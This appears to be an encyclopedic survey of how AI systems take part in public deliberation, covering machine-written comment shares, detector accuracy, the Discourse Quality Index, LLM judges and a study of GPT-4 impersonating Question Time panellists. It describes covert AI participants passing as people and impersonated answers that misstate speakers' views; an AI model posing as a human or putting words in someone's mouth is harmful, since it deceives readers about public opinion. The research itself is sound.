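# How AI-generated participation affects the quality of public deliberation

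## Public deliberation and the ways machines take part in it

Public deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons about a common question and may change their views in response. It happens in parliaments, town halls, assemblies of randomly selected citizens and, less reliably, comment threads. Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that collective decisions get part of their legitimacy from this kind of exchange among free and equal citizens, in addition to any they get from voting.

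Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, large language models (LLMs) have begun to take part in public deliberation. These AI systems, trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, now draft people's comments, post under invented names, moderate discussions and write up what a group agrees on. Much of the argument over whether this helps or harms deliberation arises because people have different machines in mind or compare them with different things.

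### Deliberation and its neighbours

*Deliberation and Development* (2015) defines deliberation, in deliberately minimal terms, as two-way communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences and values on a matter of common concern. On this account, a democratic society can reach decisions by arguing, voting or bargaining. Voting counts preferences as they stand, and bargaining trades them off. Deliberation is the only one of the three in which preferences are supposed to be open to revision.

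By that distinction, polls and petitions belong with voting, because poll respondents never hear one another and petition signers cannot amend the text. Ordinary political talk is harder to separate from deliberation, because people do respond to one another. The National Issues Forums Institute's *What Is Deliberation?* contrasts deliberation with debate, lecture and the airing of grievances. In deliberation, participants consider the drawbacks of each possible solution together, which people trying to win a debate or vent their frustration don't need to do.

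Definitions of deliberation differ on the role of agreement. The institute does not regard agreement as the aim. The Scottish Government (2024), in a guide to public participation, lists the search for agreement or consensus as a characteristic of deliberation, along with exchanging public reasons and re-examining one's preferences. Machines that write consensus statements therefore serve a goal that only some definitions include.

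*Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses four dimensions for online discussion: rationality (people justify their positions), interactivity (they listen and respond), equality (everyone has the same chance to take part) and civility. Coding schemes such as the Discourse Quality Index turn some of these into scores. A discussion can do well on some dimensions and badly on others, and a machine can easily cause this. For example, a forum full of polite, well-argued comments whose posters never read the replies would do well on rationality and civility but badly on interactivity.

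### Mini-publics

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen largely by lot, who learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their judgment. The organisers, usually a public authority, invite a random sample of residents and select from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Members first read briefing material and question experts. They then work in small groups, where a trained facilitator keeps talkative members from dominating and encourages quiet ones to speak. At the end they agree on recommendations for the authority. In a variant called deliberative polling, members answer the same questionnaire before and after the process, and the result is the change in their answers.

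The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has collected 733 such processes from 1979 to 2023. The groups are small. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper arguing for AI support of deliberation, puts citizens' assemblies at 50 to 200 people and deliberative polls at a few hundred. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had 150 members for the whole country. Most other forms of participation try to involve everyone an issue affects, but the OECD describes mini-publics as giving up that breadth so that a few people can consider the issue in depth.

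Organised forums such as assemblies let researchers measure deliberation. Organisers choose the members, so researchers know who is taking part. The event has a beginning and an end, so they can survey members before and after it, along with similar people who did not attend. They can also record the discussion. Participants in a comment thread choose themselves, come and go, and don't fill in questionnaires. The evidence that deliberation works therefore comes largely from organised forums. Enríquez and colleagues cite gains in factual knowledge, more considered positions and lasting reductions in hostility between political camps. When researchers apply measures developed for assemblies to comment threads, low scores partly reflect the lack of a briefing and a facilitator, whether people or machines wrote the comments.

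### Six roles for a machine

According to *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026), the Democratic Commons project assesses AI in five roles: moderation, translation, summarization, writing assistance and facilitation. *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, cites a catalogue of eleven uses at different stages of a citizens' assembly, from helping with the agenda to drafting consensus statements. The five roles are all supporting ones, but in open debate machines also argue, sometimes without disclosing that they are machines. It therefore helps to classify them by whose views they express and what the audience knows about them.

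An *AI-assisted contribution* comes from a person who used an LLM to find ideas, draft or edit, and who endorses the result. Behrendt and colleagues describe an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which a GPT-3 assistant suggested rewordings in real time during one-to-one chats about gun control. The conversations improved, and people felt better understood by the other person.

In a *machine-written contribution* posted under a person's name, an LLM produced most of the wording. A typical example is a LinkedIn user who has a chatbot write an entire post and publishes it under their own name and job title. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that the AI-detection company Pangram found people more willing to let AI write for them in professional settings under their real identity than on casual or anonymous platforms.

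A *disclosed AI participant* argues in a discussion and is labeled as AI. Pure examples are rare outside experiments, but the account u/VisualMod on the discussion site Reddit comes close. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an AI-powered community character that became popular in April 2023. Although it is more a mascot than a debater, users know it is AI, and Sun and colleagues note that Redditors often play along with such bots.

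A *covert AI participant* passes as a person. LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, according to Fortune (2026). Most are presumably spam without arguments, but the same software could post arguments just as well.

An *AI facilitator* helps people discuss an issue but doesn't take a side. Falk and colleagues, cited by Behrendt and colleagues, trained models to predict which comments in an online discussion need a moderator to step in, so that the system can alert a human.

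An *AI mediator* drafts a common statement for a group from its members' opinions. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. Participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that they also saw its statements as more impartial. The paper also suggests a more limited role for the machine, in which a human facilitator edits its draft before the group sees it.

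| Role | Whose view the words carry | Who can answer a reply | What the audience knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted contribution | The person's | The person | Usually nothing of the AI |
| Machine-written, under a person's name | The person's, nominally | The person, if they have thought about it | Usually nothing of the AI |
| Disclosed AI participant | Nobody's, or its operator's | The machine | That it is a machine |
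| Covert AI participant | Its operator's | The machine | They believe it is a person |
| AI facilitator | None, by design | Not applicable | Depends on the platform |
| AI mediator | The group's | The members, by criticising the draft | Usually that a machine drafted it |

These forms of participation are likely to have different effects. Help with wording can bring in people who write poorly or in a second language, which makes participation more equal, and the writers still hold views that discussion can change. Whoever rebuts a fully machine-written post may be arguing against reasons that its poster never held. A disclosed AI adds arguments without being counted as another member of the public. Readers mistake a covert one for a person, so those who judge public opinion from the thread will get it wrong even if every argument in it is sound. AI facilitators and mediators add no competing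 opinion, but their mistakes reach every participant at once, and a mediator's mistakes end up in the group's final text.

These categories overlap: Behrendt and colleagues classify the gun-control assistant as automated moderation, but it could just as easily be called a writing aid. The usual terms are even less precise. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, found that just over two-thirds of 40 popular social media platforms state rules on "AI-generated content", a term that in their usage covers both co-written and wholly machine-made material. Estimates of how much machine text is online also don't separate the two.

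### How much of online debate is machine-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center essay, puts the figure at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and at over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Both teams used the same web archive and the same open detector. Much of the gap probably arises because the Pew team reports the share of pages that the detector flags, while Visokay and colleagues correct for its false positives and false negatives and cover all languages.

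Most web pages are not debate, however, and replies in discussion threads contain far less machine-written text. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found the lowest rates of such text in those devoted to discussion. The monthly share of machine-written comments never rose above 1.28% in r/politics, while it peaked at 6 to 8% in some communities for science questions, fashion advice and teenagers. The researchers plausibly suggest that the rates are low because people come to discussion communities to express their own views. They counted only long comments that the detector marked as machine-written with 99% confidence, so these figures are minimums.

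More recent data come from Pangram, whose browser extension scans the posts its users scroll past. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the company's July 2026 report covered 1,002,627 posts from five platforms. Pangram classified more than 40% of LinkedIn posts over 250 words as fully AI-generated. On Reddit, it classified 11.6% of posts that open a thread as fully AI-generated and 98.1% of replies as human. People who install an AI detector are not typical readers. Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media that he regards the data as a lower bound because such people are likely to mute AI posters.

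AI-generated text may be less common in political posts, even on platforms where it is common overall. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, analyzed 995,629 LinkedIn posts and compared the fifth of authors who used AI most with the fifth who used it least. The heavy users wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, and the light users in 5.9%.

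*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) is the most careful study of replies. It examines whether machine-written answers were becoming more common in communities where people ask strangers for information, such as r/legaladvice and r/personalfinance. It uses 223,775 comments from 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and from 2024–25. The comments came from these informational communities, from support and curiosity communities, and from 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, that served as the comparison. Two detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, scored how machine-like each comment read. Ibrahim and Zaki then compared the change in the average score of the informational communities with the change in the hobby communities. A detector that always scores a certain kind of writer too high does so in both periods, so that bias cancels out.

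Machine text had risen no faster in the information-seeking communities. The Binoculars detector measured a rise about half a percentage point smaller there, with a margin of error from 3 points smaller to 2.2 points larger. Fast-DetectGPT showed a clear relative fall. Posts that open a thread showed a small relative rise of 2 to 3 points.

This result is reassuring only about whether machine comments grew more in some communities than in others. If they had grown equally in r/legaladvice and r/knitting, the method would return zero, and Ibrahim and Zaki state that they cannot give the share of Reddit text that is machine-written. These communities are also not places of political argument.

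### Why the true share stays uncertain

Ibrahim and Zaki also tested their detectors, and the results are a reason for caution about every figure above. They had four LLMs write replies to real Reddit posts and checked how well each detector told these from human replies. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked machine text scores as more machine-like than a randomly picked human one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Binoculars reached 0.94 on replies from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, but only 0.70 on replies from GLM-5.2, released in 2026. Fast-DetectGPT reached only 0.55 on the GLM-5.2 replies. Both detectors are therefore likely to miss many replies from the least detectable models.

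AI-written text is harder to detect in short comments. Ibrahim and Zaki could score only comments of 200 characters or more, which in the later period excluded over half of the comments in informational communities and nearly three-quarters in hobby ones. Commercial detectors also lose accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, and many comments are shorter than that. They do well on long passages unless someone tries to fool them. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three detectors on passages of about 500 words. They caught nearly all AI text written from a simple prompt, but missed 10 to 18% of it when the model had five samples of an author's prose to imitate.

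Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a detector catches a fraction $s$ of machine texts and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of human ones, then a true machine share $p$ produces a flagged share

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Pangram classified 1.9% of the Reddit replies in its data as something other than human, and it estimates that its detector raises one false alarm in 10,000. If the detector catches 90% of machine replies, the true share of machine replies is about 2.1%. If it catches half, the share is 3.8%, and if it catches a fifth, 9.5%. The catch rate, $s$, depends on which models people use and how they prompt them, which cannot be determined from the flagged replies. Visokay and colleagues estimate $s$ from collections of text of known origin and the false alarm rate, $f$, largely from pages older than ChatGPT, nearly all of which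 people wrote. They then include the remaining uncertainty in their margins of error.

Detectors score only wording, so correcting their scores can't show what role a machine played in a comment. A refugee's sincere comment that an LLM tidied up can get the same score as a bot's comment in the voice of an invented refugee. Lists of bots are also most likely to miss covert accounts. Sun and colleagues compiled a list of 3,389 Reddit bots from users' votes and expect that it undercounts malicious ones, which may delete their accounts early.

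On this evidence, machine-generated text probably made up a small minority of Reddit replies up to mid-2026, though the true share could be several times the measured one. It probably made up a large share of long LinkedIn posts. How much of the machine-generated text on either site came from covert participants is unknown.

### Compared with what

Suppose a newspaper adds an AI facilitator to its comment section, and the discussion becomes more civil but somewhat bland. The result is poor compared with a citizens' assembly, which has briefings and trained facilitators, but it may be a clear improvement on the same comment section a year earlier. If the paper had been about to close its comments because it lacked moderators, the alternative was no debate there at all, so the standard for success is even lower.

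Public discussion had serious faults before LLMs. Enríquez and colleagues note that a small number of very active accounts dominate, platforms reward outrage, and false claims travel further than their corrections. They argue that official comment periods do little better because people broadcast their views without engaging with anyone else's. Behrendt and colleagues add low turnout, repetition and so many contributions that people post their own idea and ignore the rest. Critics who hold machine-affected threads to the standard of an assembly will therefore blame the machine for faults that existed before it, and enthusiasts who compare an AI-supported forum with the worst of social media will credit AI with improvements that any competent moderator would have brought.

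AI participation compares most favourably with no participation at all, but even then it is not always better. An AI that prompts a shy person to write a first comment adds participation that would not otherwise exist. A covert AI campaign also adds activity, but a town with no forum may be better off than one that mistakes such a campaign for its residents' opinion.

Comparing discussions that include AI with earlier human threads is harder than it looks. Ibrahim and Zaki found that posting in Reddit's curiosity communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release. But the curiosity communities had already been shrinking at about that rate for at least five years. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed this existing decline to people taking their questions to ChatGPT. An experiment that randomly assigns people to discussions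 with and without AI avoids this problem, but its setting is more artificial.

When deciding about a particular tool, the fairest baseline is what would happen without it. That is seldom an assembly, since few people ever get a seat in one. For an AI facilitator the baseline is often an unmoderated thread, and for a covert AI participant it is the same thread with one fewer fake participant.

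## Scoring the talk with the Discourse Quality Index

Judging whether a machine made a discussion better or worse than its baseline requires a way to score discussions. The most established way is to score the *process quality* of the talk itself, meaning whether speakers give reasons, respect one another and respond to objections. This differs from outcome quality, which is the discussion's effect on participants' knowledge, views and shared reasoning.

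The standard measure of process quality is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues developed it for parliaments and tested it on a debate in the British House of Commons (*Measuring Political Deliberation*, 2003).

### Habermas's conditions

The DQI rests on the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including bad side effects. No authority can impose that acceptance. People have to reach it by giving and criticising reasons, so the conditions under which they talk matter a great deal.

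Steenbergen and colleagues take six conditions from Habermas and related theorists. Under these conditions, everyone competent is free to take part and to raise any claim. Speakers justify their claims. They consider the common good, and if they argue from self-interest, they show that it fits with the common good. They respect other people and their arguments. They try to reach a reasoned consensus, even if they fail. Finally, they are sincere, which means they don't misstate their preferences for strategic advantage.

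The DQI covers the first five conditions but omits sincerity, because coders would have to guess at what a speaker really wants, and their guesses could be systematically wrong. This gap may be tolerable for members of parliament, who are known people with parties and voting records. It matters far more for covert AI participants, because a fabricated comment gets the same score as a sincere one with the same wording.

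Coders ignore humour, tone of voice and the substance of the arguments. They check whether a reason connects to a conclusion but not whether the reason is true.

### The seven categories

The unit of analysis is a speech, meaning one person's contribution at one point in the debate. In each speech, coders score only the parts that contain a *demand*, a proposal about what decision should or should not be made. They skip clarifying questions and remarks unrelated to the debate.

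| Category | Scores |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision interrupts the speech; 1: normal participation |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason without a link to the demand, or only illustrations; 2: one complete inference; 3: two or more complete inferences |
| Content of justification | 0: mentions the interests of particular groups; 1: neutral; 2a: appeals to the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b: appeals to helping the least advantaged |
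| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: no explicit statement either way; 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect for other people's demands | As for groups |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions and degrades them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: explicitly values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs on another agenda; 2: offers a compromise that fits the current agenda |

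On the content of justification, one speech can receive codes 0 (group interests), 2a and 2b (both for the common good) together, because speakers often appeal to a group and to the common good in the same speech.

The Commons debate on 27 February 1998 was about women's issues. Jacqui Lait, a Conservative, suggested that parents who don't need receipts to claim a childcare allowance could spend it on washing machines. She scored 1 for level of justification because she hinted at a problem without arguing for it. David Rendel, a Liberal Democrat, scored 2 for arguing that separate taxation gives abused women the courage to leave home. Beverly Hughes of Labour scored 3 for giving three complete reasons to extend family-friendly employment policies to fathers.

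Scoring well on respect takes much less. Teresa Gorman got a 2 for respecting counterarguments by replying "I hear what the hon. Lady says". Harriet Harman, the minister who opened the debate, got the maximum of 3 for telling an opponent that she "raises an important issue", which a review of pensions was already looking into. One positive remark is enough for a 3 even if the speaker also makes negative ones. Steenbergen and colleagues left personal politeness out of the index because codes of conduct often require it, so it shows little about genuine respect.

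Two of the index's designers independently coded the 56 speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. Agreement was easy in two categories, where every speech got the same score because no speaker complained of an interruption or offered a compromise in about five hours of debate. On level of justification, the coders agreed 73% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was 0.62. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. People who had no part in designing the index might well agree less.

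To get a single score, the designers added up the categories that rose and fell together: level of justification (0 to 3), respect for groups (0 to 2) and whether the speaker appealed to the common good at all (0 or 1). The 56 speeches averaged 3.98 out of 6. The designers left out respect for other people's demands because it tended to fall as the others rose in the nine speeches where coders could score all the relevant categories. This may have happened because both parties were stressing their differences after the 1997 election.

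### Two comments about a bus

Suppose a town council proposes to end the evening service on bus route 14. It argues that the evening buses run half empty and that it needs the money elsewhere. Two invented comments appear on the council's website. The first comes from a hospital cleaner:

> Keep the evening 14. I finish at nine. When they cancelled it for roadworks I walked home along the ring road for three weeks and there is no pavement.

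The second comes from a resident who asked a chatbot to write something about the bus:

> The council's proposal is a responsible attempt to save money, and it raises a fair point about low passenger numbers. However, ending the service would leave our dedicated hospital staff without a safe way home and hit people who cannot afford a car hardest. It would also push more people to drive and increase congestion for the whole town. An hourly evening bus, reviewed after six months, would be a sensible compromise.

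| Category | Cleaner | Machine-written comment |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 1: an illustration | 3: two complete inferences |
| Content of justification | 1: no group or common good | 0, 2a and 2b: hospital staff, the whole town, people without cars |
| Respect for groups | 1 | 2: "dedicated" |
| Respect for demands | 1 | 2: "responsible" |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores the half-empty buses | 3: "a fair point" |
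| Constructive politics | 0 | 2: the hourly bus |

On the three-part total used by the DQI's designers, the cleaner scores 2 out of 6 and the machine-written comment scores 6, well above the average for members of parliament in the 1998 debate. A generous coder might give the cleaner one more point, because the DQI allows for implicit reasoning when everyone in the debate would understand it.

The machine-written comment deserves some of its lead. It answers the council's argument, which the cleaner ignores, and an hourly bus is worth considering whoever proposes it. But much of the difference comes from a few phrases, such as "dedicated" and "a fair point", that a chatbot produces without being asked. The cleaner supplies the one fact the council may not know, that the pavement is missing, but the index has no category for new information. She could raise her score to 6 by having a chatbot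 rewrite her comment, without thinking any further about the council's case.

### AQuA

Coding by hand is slow and costly. As a result, most empirical studies of deliberation contain only a few thousand speeches, according to *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the coding, first with small models trained for the task and more recently with general-purpose LLMs.

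The best-known purpose-built tool is AQuA, which scores single online comments. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024) built it from 13,069 German comments, mostly from news outlets' Facebook pages, that trained coders had scored for features such as justification, sarcasm and references to other users. The team trained 20 small add-ons to the language model BERT, each of which predicts the coders' score, from 0 to 3, for one feature.

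To combine the 20 predictions, the team brought in a second group of people. Crowd workers marked whether each of 1,742 comments enriched the discussion. The weight $w_k$ of a feature is the correlation between the coders' scores for it and the crowd's verdict. If $f_k(x)$ is the predicted score of comment $x$ on feature $k$, the total is

$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k f_k(x),$$

which the team rescales to run from 0 to 5. On that scale, a clear proposal for solving a problem adds up to 0.89 points, full justification adds up to 0.65 and a personal story up to 0.24. A genuine question subtracts up to 0.17. The cleaner would get some credit for her story on AQuA, but much less than the other comment would get for its compromise.

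AQuA and the DQI share some criteria, but automation is not the only difference between them. AQuA gives expressions of respect almost no weight and slightly lowers a comment's score for referring to what other people wrote. A few of its weights are also unreliable. Referring to another user's personal characteristics can add nearly half a point, which Behrendt and colleagues find surprising because theorists value engagement with people's positions, not their traits. The weight is probably this high because the coders found the feature in only one of the 178 comments used to estimate it.

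The trained coders agreed well with one another, and AQuA's predictions matched their scores with an average F1 of 0.78 (F1 measures accuracy, and 1 is perfect). That average somewhat overstates the tool's accuracy, because many features are rare and a model that always predicts "absent" will usually be right. For relevance to the topic, F1 was only 0.37. On English news comments that other researchers had labelled as constructive or not, AQuA identified the constructive ones with an F1 of 0.82, but the team had chosen the cut-off score that worked best on those same comments.

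One check used transcripts of Europolis, a deliberative poll on migration and climate change. The three lowest-scoring contributions were all questions. One came from someone unsure whether the group was discussing quotas. In another, which scored 0.98 out of 5, someone invited a participant named Aurore to say what she had wanted to say before the break. A discussion without such questions would be worse, and the DQI would have excluded them rather than scored them low.

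Scores like these can also affect the debate they measure. Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling (2024), in *Supporting Online Discussions*, built AQuA into adhocracy+, an open-source platform for citizen participation. The module puts up to three of the highest-scoring comments at the top of the discussion, highlights them in green and labels them "top comment". In support of this approach, an earlier study found that comment quality rose when New York Times editors highlighted good comments by hand. But an automated score would probably put the chatbot's paragraph about the bus above the cleaner's comment, and later posters would take the chatbot's paragraph as a model.

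### LLMs as judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. Researchers give it the text and a description of the criteria and ask for a score. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024), GPT-4 rated statements from video discussions on whether they gave a justification, added something new, expanded the conversation and allowed others to expand it further. Human annotators also rated statements as a check. Novelty is a useful addition because it would credit the cleaner for her point about the pavement.

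LLMs have more trouble with the DQI itself. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs apply it to 100 committee transcripts from the Israeli parliament, divided into segments of up to 1,500 words. They measured agreement among the models with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.40 across all categories but 0.08 on level of justification, so the models hardly agreed about how well speakers had argued. When an LLM wrote new criteria after reading sample transcripts, alpha rose to between 0.57 and 0.58. Across the sets of criteria, agreement tended to be highest on respect and decorum.

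The long segments may be part of the problem because they mix many speakers' arguments, whereas the human coders of 1998 scored one speech at a time. The models may also have needed examples. Shizgal and colleagues cite work by Bosley, who included coded examples in the prompt and got agreement on the DQI comparable to that of human coders.

Agreement among models would not prove that they are right. Shizgal and colleagues argue that models from different developers have different biases, so a score they all share is unlikely to reflect the biases of one. But Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that models in general start out with similar views because they learn from overlapping text. He also cites research in which LLM judges agreed on surface features while missing the substance.

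Comparison with people is therefore the more important check. Shizgal and colleagues compared the DQI totals with the verdicts of a seventh LLM, which judged every three-turn exchange in the transcripts as good or bad deliberation. The two rankings of the 100 meetings correlated at 0.59. The seventh model had matched human experts on 82% of 50 test exchanges, but the team had discarded exchanges on which the experts disagreed, which were probably the hard ones. A judge can give stable scores that are consistently wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two LLM judges with nine people on 300 machine-generated responses. The people's ratings correlated at 0.97 on average, so disagreement among them could explain little of any gap between their ratings and the judges' scores.

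The most important risk for AI participation is that a machine judge will favour machine prose. The checks on AQuA and on the DQI scores from Israel don't address this, because people produced all the comments and speeches in them. A scorer that works well on human comments has learned which features go with good comments when people write them. LLMs produce many of those features even when the reasoning is poor, and an LLM judge may also favour the same style of writing. To test for this, researchers could take pairs of comments that make the same points, one written by a person and one by an LLM, and compare LLM judges' scores with human scores, though human scores may not be neutral either.

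### The Question Time experiment

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, asked people in Britain to rate answers from *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel of politicians and other public figures answers questions from the audience. The study used 520 answers by 112 panellists from 30 episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote another answer to the same question. The researchers instructed the model to mimic the panellist in about 200 words and a conversational tone, and gave it only the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article as background.

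In June 2024 the team recruited 948 people to represent the British adult population. The participants believed that all the answers came from the programme. Each rated eight answers on five-point scales for some or all of three qualities: authenticity (how likely it was that the named person had really said this), relevance to the question, and coherence. Some participants saw one answer at a time, some saw the real and generated answers side by side, and others saw one answer with a short biography of the speaker.

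The generated answers did better in every comparison. The table gives the effect size $r$, which is 0 if neither kind of answer does better and 1 if every difference is in the same direction.

| What participants saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Both answers side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| One answer with a biography | 0.25 | Not rated | Not rated |

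Authenticity ratings fell clearly when Herbold and colleagues attached a real answer to the wrong panellist, so participants were not simply accepting whatever they read. Two people rating the same answer agreed only modestly, which makes the rating of any single answer noisy, but the averages over 520 pairs are reliable.

Participants judged that the generated answer differed in content from the panellist's in about half of the pairs. The researchers read 50 of those differing pairs closely and found that the LLM had taken a different position from the panellist in 13. They estimated that about 13% of all the generated answers would misstate the person's view. In another 14 pairs only the LLM had answered the question, and in two only the panellist had.

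The style also differed. Panellists often used phrases like "I think", which the LLM hardly ever used. The LLM had a more varied vocabulary, used more abstract nouns, and repeated far more of the words in the question. Participants did not take any of this as a sign that something was wrong.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the panellists, who spoke live on national television. Participants read a transcript of their speech next to text composed for reading. The team ruled out differences in length and spelling as explanations, but false starts and half-finished sentences look worse on the page than they sound. The instructions also told the model repeatedly to answer only the question. The gap would probably have been smaller if both sides had written their answers, as people do in comment threads. But GPT-4 Turbo was several generations old by the time the study appeared, and newer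 models may do better.

The DQI has no categories for relevance or coherence, though coherence is close to level of justification. If people prefer machine prose on these qualities, a scorer trained to match human ratings may learn the same preference, and comparing its scores with human ratings will not reveal the problem.

Authenticity has two meanings here. Participants rated whether an answer sounded like the panellist, whereas Habermas uses the word to mean that speakers do not deceive others about their intentions. The generated answers all lacked authenticity in his sense, since the panellist had never said those words, yet participants rated them as more authentic than the real ones. If researchers tried to fill the gap in the DQI by asking readers how sincere a comment seems, covert AI participants could score very well.

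Low relevance is not always a fault in the discussion. A minister who avoids a question about tax tells the audience something about the government's plans. An LLM that answers on the minister's behalf removes that information and may replace it with a position the minister doesn't hold.

After rating the answers, over 85% of participants said that any use of AI in public debates should be disclosed, and most doubted that AI could contribute anything valuable to them. More than 90% kept their opinions when the researchers revealed which answers an LLM had written. Those who changed their minds tended to become both more favourable to AI in debates and more convinced of the need for regulation.

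### From a high score to good deliberation

Bächtiger and Lindell note that researchers had never set DQI thresholds for high and low quality, a problem that predates LLMs. They quote the political theorist John Dryzek's complaint that it is hard to tell from the index whether deliberation in a given case was any good, and they address this by using a best-practice case as a benchmark. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing debates than to judging whether a single debate was good.

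A more basic difficulty is that good discussion may not produce good results. Flechtner cites research on human groups in which respectful, well-run discussions failed to improve people's understanding. He also reports that groups of LLMs talking among themselves score about as well on AQuA as the people at Europolis, which is a reason to interpret the score cautiously.

A high score is usually taken as evidence of good deliberation because a person who gives two complete reasons and responds to the other side has generally had to think about both. Suppose half of the people in a forum have thought an issue through, and 60% of them write high-scoring comments, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 86% of the high-scoring comments come from people who have thought about the issue. If chatbots raise the 10% to 60%, that share falls to half, the same as in the forum as a whole. Scores are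 higher overall, but a high score no longer helps identify who has thought about the issue.

A rise in a forum's average DQI score since 2022 is therefore weak evidence of better deliberation. The index is still informative where people speak without access to an LLM, as in a recorded citizens' assembly. Elsewhere, it can still identify insults and unsupported assertions, because these are poor contributions whoever writes them.

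Adding up scores for single comments doesn't measure whether people listen, even in purely human discussions, so a forum whose posters never read the replies can still score well. The Listening Quality Index, by the theorist Mary Scudder, partly addresses this by including whether speakers feel heard.

### From parliament to the comment thread

Some of the DQI's categories don't work outside parliament. The clearest case is participation, which records whether a speaker is interrupted. Nobody can interrupt a written comment, so every comment would get full marks. The score would miss the real obstacles, which are that some people never find the forum, lack the time or confidence to post, or see their comments buried. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that parliaments are unusual in this respect and that the index would need extra codes for other settings.

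The rule that coders score only demands also has a greater effect on online comments than on parliamentary debate. Members of parliament are there to argue for or against proposals, whereas commenters ask questions, correct facts, tell stories and make jokes, which the DQI doesn't score unless they come with a proposal. If the cleaner had left out "Keep the evening 14" and described only her walk home, coders would have had to decide whether her story implied a demand. Chatbots readily supply a proposal, so a larger share of machine-written comments would probably be scored.

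Respect for counterarguments is also harder to score in an online thread than in a parliamentary debate, where members know the opposing case. In a thread of 400 comments, coders have to decide which objections a poster should have seen. If they include objections from all 400, nearly everyone scores 0 for ignoring something, but if they include only the comment directly above, a chatbot that has read just that comment can score 3.

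Threads are also repetitive, as the previous section noted, but scoring each comment separately misses this. A hundred comments giving the same two good reasons for saving the bus would all score highly, though readers learn nothing from the last 99. A measure of novelty helps only if the judge compares each comment with those before it.

Researchers can instead start from a coding scheme designed for ordinary people. *Measuring Deliberation's Content* presents one for analysing what face-to-face and online groups actually do when asked to deliberate. Such a scheme avoids assumptions drawn from parliamentary debate, but coders can still judge only the words.

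In parliament, voters and journalists can at least partly make up for the lack of a sincerity score by comparing what members say with how they vote and questioning them about any difference. Coders have no voting record to compare with an anonymous comment about the bus, and often cannot tell whether a resident wrote it.

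## Measuring what a group gains by deliberating

Residents could spend a whole evening discussing bus route 14 politely and with good reasons, yet understand the problem no better than before. They would still score high on the DQI, because it measures only the discussion. To measure outcome quality, researchers question the participants, usually before and after the event. Fluent machine prose gives less of an advantage here than on process scores, since a resident who posts a chatbot's paragraph still has to answer the questionnaire herself.

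### Before-and-after surveys

Deliberative polls are the best-known way to measure what a group gains by deliberating. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which developed the method, has run more than 150 of them, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). Researchers can use the surveys in these polls to measure how much participants learn, how their opinions change and how coherent their preferences are.

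*Knowledge gain* is the rise in the share of factual questions that participants answer correctly. If 30% of participants know how many people ride the number 14 in the evening before the event and 70% know afterwards, the gain is 40 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the briefing material, so to measure what the discussion adds, organisers would need a second group that gets the same briefing but doesn't discuss it. This matters for AI because a chatbot that answers residents' questions one by one could raise their scores without the residents hearing from one another.

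*Opinion change* is the difference between participants' views before and after deliberation. The net figure can hide individual changes. If 20 of 100 members switch from keeping the bus to ending it and another 20 switch the other way, the net change is zero, although 40 people changed their minds. A large change doesn't prove that the deliberation was good. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Deliberation Happens* that opinions also shift through group polarization, in which members push one another towards more extreme positions.

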